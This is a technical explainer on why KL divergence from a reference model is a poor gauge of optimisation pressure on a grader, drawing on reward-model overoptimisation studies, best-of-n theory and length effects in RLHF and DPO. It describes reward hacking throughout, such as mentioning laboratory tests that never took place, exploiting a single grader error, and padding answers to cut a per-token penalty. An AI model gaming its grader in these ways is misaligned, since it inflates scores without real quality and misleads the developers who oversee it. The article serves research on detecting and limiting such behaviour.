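# How KL divergence from a reference model misstates the pressure on a grader

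## What does KL from a reference model measure, and why is it read as pressure on a grader?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. People who train language models use it mostly to compare a model after a round of training with the same model before it. Much of that training pushes the model towards answers that an automatic grader rates highly. Graders make mistakes, and enough pushing will produce answers that score well because of those mistakes, so developers want to know how hard they have pushed, and they usually look at KL to find out.

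Suppose a company runs a model that answers household questions, and a customer asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The model could write many different answers, each with some probability. That distribution over answers to a prompt is the *policy*, and training changes it. The company can't pay people to judge millions of training answers, so it uses a *grader*, meaning any automatic scorer: a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer), a rule that checks a result, or another language model acting as judge. The grader gives each answer a number, the *grader score*. The answer's *true quality* is whether it gets the shirt clean, which is what the company cares about. The company measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed *reference model*. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is most often the instruction-tuned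 model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same training run.

### The definition, and the sum over tokens

Fix a prompt. Write P(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and Q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible answer. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is how many times likelier an answer has become, and KL is the average of its logarithm over the answers the policy now gives. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a set of prompts, researchers report the average over prompts.

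The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gave that answer one time in a thousand, the KL is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the reference model gave it one time in 22,000, the KL would be about 10 nats.

KL is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's own answers. If training removes answers that together had probability one half under the reference model and leaves the rest in proportion, KL is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy instead gives a particular answer one time in ten, and that answer had probability one in a billion under the reference model, it alone contributes about 1.8 nats. Swapping P and Q would change both numbers and make the first infinite. This is why Lambert calls the phrase "KL distance" colloquial, since a true distance is the same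 in both directions.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text so far, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ] = Σ ln [ P(token | text so far) / Q(token | text so far) ]

The KL of whole answers is the expected sum of the per-token log-ratios, with answers sampled from the policy. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token answer totals 6 nats and a 1,000-token answer totals 20. Some software logs the per-token average and some logs the total, so a reported KL is hard to interpret without knowing which it is. From here on, KL means the total over the whole answer.

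The number of possible answers is endless, so the sum over them can't be computed exactly and every reported KL is an estimate from samples. The plain method draws answers from the policy and averages their log-ratios. Its estimate is right on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative value. K3, a popular alternative due to John Schulman, adds a correction that keeps every contribution at or above zero. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared estimators on GPT-2, a small model, tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain method gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. K3, applied to whole answers, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and they trace the discrepancy to numerical instability. Their own estimator computes the exact KL at each token position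 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 is right on average only for tokens drawn from the policy itself. The choice of estimator matters more when the estimate is used in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that subtracting the plain estimate from the score gave stable runs on mathematics problems, while subtracting K3 instead could make training collapse.

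### How a penalty turns KL into a price

The link between this statistic and pressure on a grader comes from the way developers set up training. The standard aim is to find the policy P that maximises

(average grader score under P) − β · KL(P‖Q)

The second term is the *KL penalty*, and β, a positive number, is its weight. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the same formula serves whether the scores come from human preferences or from a program that checks correctness. The best policy has a simple form. Writing s(y) for the grader score of answer y and W for the best policy,

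W(y) = Q(y) · exp( s(y)/β ) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the score gives s(y) = β · ln [W(y)/Q(y)] + β · ln Z. Putting that into the training objective, the terms in Q cancel, and what remains is

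β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖W)

Only the last term depends on P, and it reaches its best value, zero, when P equals W. Maximising the penalised score therefore means moving the policy towards W, a fixed target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) starts from this equivalence.

The penalty subtracts β points of score for every nat of KL. With β at 0.1, a change to the policy that adds a nat of KL is worth making only if it raises the average score by at least a tenth of a point. At the optimum, the last small change raises the score by as much as it raises the penalty. No other policy with the same KL has a higher average score than W. If the developer lowers β and solves again, KL and score both rise. So for one grader, one reference model and one set of prompts, the optima lie on a single rising curve, and either number determines the other. *Theoretical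 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain in average score equals β times the sum of the KL from W to Q and the KL from Q to W.

The gain in score also has an upper limit that holds away from this curve. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the gain is at most a constant times the square root of KL if very high and very low scores are rare enough under the reference model (the technical condition is sub-Gaussian tails). Quadrupling the KL therefore only doubles the limit. Under that condition, a small KL rules out a large gain, but a large KL is not evidence of one.

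Experimental practice reinforced the reading of KL as pressure on the grader. Lambert recounts, in *Lecture 10* of his course on this kind of training, that the first work to use it on language models set a target KL instead of a fixed β. A controller raised β whenever the policy had moved too far and lowered it whenever the policy had moved too little. Runs with different random seeds then finished at the same KL, which made them comparable. When experimenters hold KL equal across runs, they can easily come to call it the amount of optimisation. Researchers speak of a *KL budget*, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which plotted scores against KL, described it as "a resource to be spent".

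This reasoning concerns the optimum, which training runs do not reach. The common algorithms maximise stand-ins for the penalised objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible score at each KL for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. They then trained models with PPO and GRPO, two familiar reinforcement-learning methods for language models. Even the best runs from a wide search over settings stayed well below the estimated best score at every KL tested, so those policies had moved further from the reference model than their scores required.

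Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the systems whose developers dropped it, and he shows a run with β at zero in which the software still logged KL from the reference model. The logged curve looks the same on a dashboard as one from a penalised run, but nothing in the training objective made the policy keep KL low. The argument that KL indicates pressure because it is penalised therefore doesn't apply to this curve.

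### Distance, pressure and hacking

The wine stain helps to keep apart three quantities that the price picture runs together.

KL measures how far a model has moved from the reference model. Suppose the model used to open its answers in many different ways, and after training it opens every one with "Good question". This raises KL, perhaps by several nats, but the grader gives the same score with or without the phrase.

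*Pressure on the grader* is how far optimisation has moved answers towards those the grader scores highly. If the grader gives more points to answers that name a definite method, and the model now recommends cold water and salt far more often than before, that is pressure. The change may be welcome, since cold water and salt might be good advice.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the grader score by means that do not raise true quality. Suppose the grader also gives points for mentioning a laboratory test, and training makes the model mention tests that never took place. The score rises, but the shirt stays red. The underlying worry is Goodhart's law. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the law's older wording, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone puts pressure on it in order to control things. Reward hacking is one form of that breakdown. How much hacking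 a given amount of pressure produces depends on the grader's faults.

Theory connects the three in one case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the best policy for an imperfect grader with the best policy for true quality, at the same β. The shortfall in true quality depends on the exponential of the grader's error on each answer divided by β. Lowering β increases KL and can also make the same grader errors reduce true quality far more, which is a reasonable cause for concern about a run that has moved far from the reference model. But KL alone does not determine the shortfall, which is zero for an error-free grader however far the policy moves.

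### Splitting KL into what shows in the score and what does not

KL has a property that makes the difference between distance and pressure exact. Let T be any feature of an answer: its length, its language, whether it contains a list, the score it receives. The probability of an answer is the probability of its feature value t multiplied by the probability of that answer among all answers with the same value. This holds for the policy and for the reference model, so the log-ratio separates into two terms:

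ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ] = ln [ P(t) / Q(t) ] + ln [ P(y | t) / Q(y | t) ]

Averaging over the policy's answers gives

KL(P‖Q) = KL of the feature + average KL among answers with the same feature value

where the policy's own frequencies of t weight the average. Neither term can be negative. It follows that the KL of a feature never exceeds the KL of the whole answers, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The split is an identity, so it needs no assumption about how anyone trained the policy. It holds for each prompt separately and survives averaging over prompts. One caution applies when using it with several features: their shares can overlap. If longer answers also score higher, some of the same movement will appear both in the KL of length and in the KL of the score, and the two need not add up to anything meaningful.

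Now let T be the grader score. The KL of the score, the *visible part*, measures movement that changes the distribution of scores. The remainder, the *hidden part*, measures movement among answers that the grader scores alike, which never changes that distribution.

The hidden part is exactly zero for the ideal policy W, the optimum of the penalised objective. W multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, so answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. All of W's KL is therefore visible, which justifies reading it as pressure on the grader. For any other policy, the total KL doesn't determine how much is visible and how much is hidden.

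An example with four answers shows this. Answers A and B both recommend cold water and salt, A in prose and B as a numbered list. Answers C and D both recommend a dry cleaner, C in prose and D as a list. The grader gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 0.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL (nats) | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
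| More cold water | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| More prose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Mostly answer A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.446 | 0.193 | 0.253 |
| More dry cleaner | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

The policies "more cold water" and "more prose" have exactly the same KL, 0.193, but "more cold water" raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.8, while "more prose" changes only the layout of the answers. "More cold water" is the ideal policy for β = 0.72, and it satisfies the exchange rule. Its KL in the other direction is 0.223, and 0.72 × (0.193 + 0.223) is 0.30, the gain in score. "Mostly answer A" reaches the same average score with more than twice the KL, because it also shifts toward prose.

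As the last row shows, the visible part reflects any change in the distribution of scores, including a change for the worse, so it has to be read together with the average score. No entry in the table depends on true quality. If cold water and salt turned out to do nothing for cotton, "more cold water" would be reward hacking, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

The split is most useful when scores are coarse. A reward model that outputs scores with many decimals may give nearly every answer its own score. The score then identifies the answer, and the visible part accounts for nearly all of the KL only because the scores are so precise. Anyone applying the split to such a grader has to group scores into bands wide enough that the differences between them matter.

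Suppose a grader only passes or fails an answer, and the reference model passes on 10% of attempts at some problem while the policy passes on 90%. The change in pass rate accounts for 1.76 nats of KL. That part would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, if the policy always passed. If the measured KL on that problem is 30 nats, at least 27.7 of them come from differences among answers with the same verdict. Some of those differences may have been necessary to raise the pass rate, since a model that finds the solution by a new method will write different passing answers as well as more of them.

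## Why do reinforcement learning and best-of-n reach the same score at different KL?

A developer can use a grader without training the model. In *best-of-n*, the developer draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one the grader scores highest. The kept answers follow a new distribution, so best-of-n is a policy with its own KL from the reference model, and Gao and colleagues plotted it alongside trained models in 2022. Later researchers used KL to measure how hard a method had optimised, although Gao and colleagues had warned against using it to compare methods.

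### The experiment behind the yardstick

Tracking true quality throughout an optimisation run would have taken a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" grader's scores as a substitute for true quality. This grader was a reward model of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for checking. They then optimised answers against a small grader and recorded how the gold score changed.

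The answers came from GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had first been trained on human demonstrations. Each model, as it stood after this supervised training, was the reference for its own runs. The reinforcement-learning runs used PPO, with no KL penalty except in one experiment. The design captures the small grader's errors in matching the gold grader's scores, but not any mismatch between those gold scores and what people want.

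With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small grader's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of KL, and setting the reference model's average gold score to zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and change smoothly with the size of the small grader. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the small grader's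 own score.

Scores on single questions are much noisier than the curves. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter grader, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-1,000 chose a sentence about tornadoes, which the small grader scored much higher but the gold grader scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a sentence about potholes, which the gold grader scored higher than "A sponge".

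KL worked well for comparing policies optimized with the same method. For example, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. In Gao's forum thread, the team said they used KL mostly because earlier work did, and because it limits how far a model's token probabilities can move.

### What n draws amount to in nats

Nobody has to estimate the KL of best-of-n from samples, because there is a formula for it:

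KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL formula for best-of-n gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.69 nats.

To derive the KL formula for best-of-n, let u be the share of reference answers that score below a given answer. For a random reference answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the best of n draws multiplies the probability of an answer at u by n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

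This works only if the draws are all different and never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which the grader prefers. The policy can at most give the preferred answer every time, so its KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the developer takes more draws.

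The formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely answer. At n = 1,000 that multiplier is about two million, so the guarantee is useful only when every answer is much rarer than one in a million. Long, open-ended answers are usually that rare, but short factual ones are not. On a question about the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n = 20.

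Pass-or-fail graders raise the same problem, since most draws tie. At the 10% pass rate of the earlier example, the KL of best-of-n can never exceed 2.3 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. For graders without ties, Beirami and colleagues offer a replacement formula that uses only n and the reference model's probability for the winning answer. Its estimates were close to the exact KL in their tests. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that the average estimate is never below the true value.

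*Theoretical Guarantees* has changed how theorists use the formula. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), which relates best-of-n to the ideal penalised policy as answers grow long, uses it only as an upper bound. But the correction does not make KL a common scale for the two methods. Gao and colleagues computed their best-of-n values with the old formula, so any error overstated best-of-n's distance from the reference model. Removing the error would widen the KL gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

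### How far training moves the model

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same rise in gold score, and the same later fall. The two methods build up KL differently. Best-of-n always searches around the reference model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. One would expect this if the steps keep moving the policy in the same direction, because for small changes KL behaves like a squared distance, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the KL.

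Comparing the two methods at equal KL therefore means comparing runs at different stages of optimisation. At 10 nats, best-of-n has selected the highest-scoring of 60,000 candidates, while a PPO run may have barely begun to raise its score. Someone who sees less reward hacking in the PPO run at that point could easily credit PPO, when the run is only at an earlier stage.

Gao and colleagues then plotted the gold score against the small grader's score instead of KL, and the two methods looked much more alike. Some differences remained. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the grader score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score later peaked higher. The grader score is therefore a better, though imperfect, common scale than KL here.

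*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up with public models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold grader. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, a KL of about 8.4 nats, while the PPO plots extend to 150 nats. Lambert also describes PPO's KL as much higher than best-of-n's.

The figures of 8.4 and 150 support the direction of the gap, but their ratio is little evidence of its size. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average *squared* log-ratio, which is close to the true value only when the log-ratios are small. If every whole answer had a log-ratio of 17.3, the KL would be 17.3 nats, but this estimator would give about 150. Coste and colleagues caution that the two scales differ partly because of how KL was calculated.

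### Where the extra nats go

The aim of reinforcement learning does not by itself require more KL than best-of-n. The ideal penalised policy reweights answers by score alone, and so does best-of-n, whose weights depend on the score's rank. The hidden part of the KL is therefore zero for both.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n also perform nearly equally well at a given KL. This comparison assumes that the grader score is an answer's rank among the reference model's answers, with no ties, and that success is how often the policy's answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model. The table adds a third method that Beirami and colleagues analyse, in which the developer draws answers until one passes a threshold.

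| Win rate | KL of ideal policy | KL of best-of-n | KL of drawing until a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.617 | 0.636 (n = 4) | 0.916 |
| 90% | 1.303 | 1.308 (n = 9) | 1.609 |
| 99% | 3.605 | 3.605 (n = 99) | 3.912 |

Drawing answers until one scores above a threshold also reweights answers by score alone, yet at an 80% win rate its KL is 44% higher than best-of-4's. It treats every answer above the threshold alike, so it has to cut off more of the distribution to reach the same win rate. It needs only 2.5 draws on average, while best-of-4 always takes four, so KL doesn't measure computation either.

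Differences of this kind are too small to explain the KL gap between PPO and best-of-n. The hidden part of the KL is a better candidate. If a trained policy and best-of-n produced exactly the same distribution of grader scores, their visible parts would be equal, and any extra KL in the trained policy would be hidden. Gao and colleagues compared average scores and did not measure the visible and hidden parts separately, so this explanation is an inference. It fits their remark that some changes to a policy are "orthogonal to the reward signal" and add KL without changing either score.

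Gradient training makes such changes easily. In the wine-stain example, suppose a training batch happens to contain the prose answer that recommends cold water and salt, but not the numbered list with the same advice. The update makes the prose answer more likely but doesn't reinforce the list, which would have earned the same score. It also changes parameters that the model uses for every other answer, so prose may become more common in advice about dry cleaning. Best-of-n doesn't change the parameters, and when both answers are among the draws, the list is as likely to be picked as the prose answer.

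The two methods also differ in how KL is spread across prompts. With a fixed number of draws, best-of-n has about the same KL on every prompt where the formula holds. A trained policy that averages 10 nats might have 1 nat on nine prompts out of ten and 91 on the tenth.

### A penalty that raised only the grader's score

If untargeted movement accounts for the gap, a KL penalty should help, because it discourages such movement. When Gao and colleagues trained with penalties of various weights, the penalised runs did get higher scores from the small grader than unpenalised runs at the same KL, but their gold scores were no better. A heavier penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping an unpenalised run early would have done.

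Most likely, the penalty moved KL from the hidden part to the visible part, and the extra visible movement exploited the small grader's errors. If so, the penalised policy put more pressure on the grader at equal KL without any gain in true quality. In leogao's thread, the team guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that something odd happens during those steps.

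It is unclear how far the result generalises. Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and in the thread they report that it held on some other tasks but not in some other settings. Lambert states the opposite as a general rule, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Coste and colleagues found that when they trained against a single grader, a penalty weight of 0.2 stopped the gold score from falling but significantly reduced performance. This doesn't decide between the two claims, because it concerns where a run ends up, and stopping early might have worked as well.

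### Does the extra KL make training more dangerous?

Researchers argued over this in the comments on a forum post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One side argued that the ideal KL-penalised policy reweights the model's answers by score, as best-of-n does, so there is no general reason to expect more reward hacking from it than from best-of-n.

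The other side replied that training changes how the model produces answers. It might strengthen what makes answers look good without strengthening what makes them true. Best-of-n can only select among the reference model's answers, in which looking good and being true are still correlated. On this view, 30 nats of training could do more harm than taking the best of e^30 (about ten trillion) draws. An opponent pointed out that nobody will ever take that many draws, and that it is far from clear that doing so would be safe.

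A commenter's toy example makes the disagreement precise. Let grader score and true quality both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8 (a value chosen here for the arithmetic). Three policies reach the same average grader score:

| Policy | Grader score | True quality | KL | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal penalised policy | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0 |
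| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 0 |
| Training that shifts only the grader score | 3.24 | 0 | 14.59 | 5.25 | 9.34 |

In the last row, training has broken the link between score and quality. All of the damage comes from the hidden part of the KL, so a policy can get worse even when its distribution of scores doesn't change. A KL penalty would push a policy away from that row, because the same score can be reached at a KL of 5.25 nats.

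Another comment showed that a single large grading error can dominate the ideal penalised policy. Suppose a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the grader mistakenly gives one faulty sentence 100,000. Picking at random among the sentences above 99 returns the faulty one about once in 10,000 tries. The ideal policy multiplies its probability by exp(100,000/β) before normalisation. Even with β at 5,000, which raises the probability of the best ordinary sentence by only 2% relative to the worst, the policy produces the faulty sentence more than 99% of the time. Safety under a penalty therefore depends on how large the grader's worst errors are. Capping the scores would prevent this failure.

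Both sides cited Gao and colleagues, one for the similar relation between grader score and gold score under the two methods, and the other for the much higher KL of reinforcement learning at an equal grader score. When someone objected that the main runs had no KL penalty, the reply was that the penalised runs also had far more KL than best-of-n at the same grader score. The shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in their PPO and GRPO runs is consistent with this.

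Reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n, so training in these experiments did not break the link between score and quality in the way shown in the last row of the table. But the policies had at most 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They expected that their curves might not hold for models that can.

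## How much KL goes on longer or differently styled answers?

Trained models often write longer answers than their reference models, with different phrasing and layout. Both changes add KL whether or not the grader gives points for them. Length adds KL because the model changes when it stops and because each extra token is another place where it can differ from the reference model.

### The cost of stopping later

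Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model against a grader and saw its answers grow from 100 tokens on average to 230. As a simplification, suppose that after each token the reference model stops with probability 1/100 and the policy with probability 1/230, and that the two agree on everything else. The KL of one such choice between stopping and going on is

(1/230) · ln(100/230) + (229/230) · ln[ (229/230) / (99/100) ] ≈ 0.00205 nats

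An average answer contains 230 of these choices, so the KL is about 0.47 nats. In general, if the mean length changes by a factor r, the KL is close to r − 1 − ln r. Doubling the length gives 0.31 nats, and a tenfold increase gives 6.7. Cutting the mean from 100 tokens to 32 also gives 0.47 nats, so you can't tell from the KL whether answers became longer or shorter.

If the policy also differs slightly in word choice, by 0.02 nats per token, the extra 130 tokens add 2.6 nats, more than five times the KL from stopping later. The first 100 tokens add another 2.0 nats, which brings the total to 5.07.

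Splitting KL by answer length gives 0.47 nats for length and 4.6 nats for differences among answers of equal length. Yet if the policy went back to 100-token answers with the same drift per token, its KL would drop by 3.07 nats, from 5.07 to 2.0. The KL of the length distribution therefore understates how much of the total depends on length.

The 0.47 figure assumes a reference model whose answer lengths vary widely. Because the model has a constant chance of stopping at each token, about a tenth of its answers already reach 230 tokens. If its lengths instead followed a bell curve centered on 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, shifting the same curve to center on 230 would add 9.4 nats of KL. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so stopping later probably added well over 0.47 nats.

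*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in reasoning models, which may make several attempts at a problem within one answer. It separates the model's single decisions, such as whether to try again, from the text of each attempt. A changed decision adds to the KL penalty once, but changed wording adds to it at every token, and an attempt can run to hundreds of tokens. A model can therefore become much more likely to try again with little increase in KL, if it writes the new attempt much as the reference model would.

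### Totals and per-token averages can disagree

Dividing whole-answer KL by the number of tokens removes much of the effect of length, but it can reverse the ranking of two runs. In the table, the first run keeps the reference model's answer lengths and diverges from it by 0.03 nats per token. The second run is the toy case above.

| Run | Mean length | KL per token | KL per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
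| Short answers, more drift | 100 | 0.030 | 3.00 |
| Long answers, less drift | 230 | 0.022 | 5.07 |

The short-answer run moved further from the reference model as measured by average KL per token, but the long-answer run moved further as measured by total KL. A chart's label may not show which measure the developers logged. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, describes one logged metric as the "mean" KL between the trained and reference models, which could be a mean over tokens or over answers.

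Even a per-token average can be computed in two ways. If one answer is 10 tokens long, another is 990, and each has a total log-ratio of 1 nat, pooling the tokens gives 0.002 nats per token. Averaging within each answer first, and then across the two, gives 0.051.

The per-token average also depends on how the model's software splits text into tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "2024" may take one to four tokens, and rare words receive a higher total penalty because they split into more pieces. The guide also notes that the first piece of a word largely determines the rest. The effect on the total should therefore usually be small, since a nearly certain token adds little KL. But the per-token average falls whenever the same text takes more tokens.

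Whether KL is summed or averaged over tokens also matters during training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which penalises a model's KL from a teacher model, points out that the strength of a summed penalty is effectively β times the answer's length, which can favour short answers. Averaging removes this link, but it lets the model lower its penalty by padding. A 100-token answer with 3 nats of KL averages 0.03 nats per token. Adding 130 tokens that the reference model would have written anyway lowers the average to 0.013.

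### What longer answers did for the grader score

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the gain from training came from length alone. They used Llama-7B models and three sets of preference data, WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). For each set, they trained a reward model as the grader, then optimised a supervised model against it with PPO. The reference was the supervised model before PPO, when it had been trained on example answers but not against a grader.

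They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the grader's scores before and after training within each band. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each band, estimates the gain in score that doesn't come from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, supervised model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, penalty weight 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
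| Mean tokens, penalty weight 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of gain not due to length, weight 0.04 | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Share of gain not due to length, weight 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate over supervised model, learned grader | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over supervised model, length-only grader | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT almost the whole gain came from length. The estimate that only 2% came from anything else is shaky, because few answers from before and after training had comparable lengths. Partly for this reason, Singhal and colleagues added the heavier penalty to the comparison, which put that share at 15%. On Stack the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain by writing more. These percentages are shares of the gain in grader score, so they don't measure how much of the KL went on length.

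For the last row, the team replaced the learned grader with a formula that gave the most points to answers of a chosen length. Models trained on this formula beat the supervised model about as often as models trained on the learned grader. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models picked the winners, and they may have favoured longer answers.

But the panel's bias doesn't explain everything. When the team drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. Training it without a KL penalty lengthened its answers to 167 tokens and lowered its win rate to 53%.

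The ideal penalised policy for a length-only grader would have changed only how often each length occurs. Training seems to have also changed what the model wrote at a given length, and the panel liked the result. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which led the model to write more descriptive answers. If that is right, some of the KL came from changes that improved the answers but did not affect the grader's score.

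Tripling the penalty weight had no consistent effect on length. It nearly halved answer length on WebGPT, barely changed it on Stack and slightly increased it on RLCD. It also lowered the grader score on all three datasets. Length's share of the score gain fell from 98% to 85% on WebGPT and from 47% to 43% on Stack, but rose from 73% to 81% on RLCD. A penalty makes a policy favour the changes that raise the score most per nat, and writing more may be one of them where the grader strongly rewards length.

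These experiments from 2023 used 7-billion-parameter models and small public datasets. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but comparing answers of equal length still works with any grader.

### Length when there is no separate grader

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The policy is also an implicit grader, which scores an answer y as β · ln [P(y)/Q(y)]. KL is the average of that log-ratio over the policy's answers, so in DPO it equals the average implicit score divided by β.

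Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue), yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long. Length explained little or none of the variation in the implied score on the training pairs, but 30% to 46% of it on the models' own answers. The implied score is proportional to the log-ratio between the trained and reference models, so longer answers tended to have moved further from the reference model. These percentages describe variation between answers, and length's share of the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, could be quite different.

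Park and colleagues also examined whether length could serve as a proxy for KL, and found only a weak correlation between them. They had added a length penalty to DPO. Models trained with this penalty and a low β matched the average length of high-β models trained without it, but had significantly higher KL and won more comparisons, so changes other than length were adding KL and improving the answers.

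One pair of dialogue runs shows how badly KL can rank models. The ordinary run reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, its length and KL kept rising but its win rate didn't. The length-penalised run improved steadily and finished two epochs with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the ordinary run's KL and almost half the length. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, so the shorter answers did better despite that bias.

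*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found a similar link between length and KL when it compared several preference-training methods, each at its best settings. SimPO and LN-DPO, which adjust for length, gave shorter answers and had lower KL than DPO. Across the top tenth of settings, however, DPO had the lower KL, because many of its runs had failed to learn anything beyond the supervised model.

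A small KL budget may not keep length under control. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how well the length of an answer predicted its log-ratio. Length predicted it better in smaller models and, at every model size, better under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features of the preference data, and length is one of the simplest.

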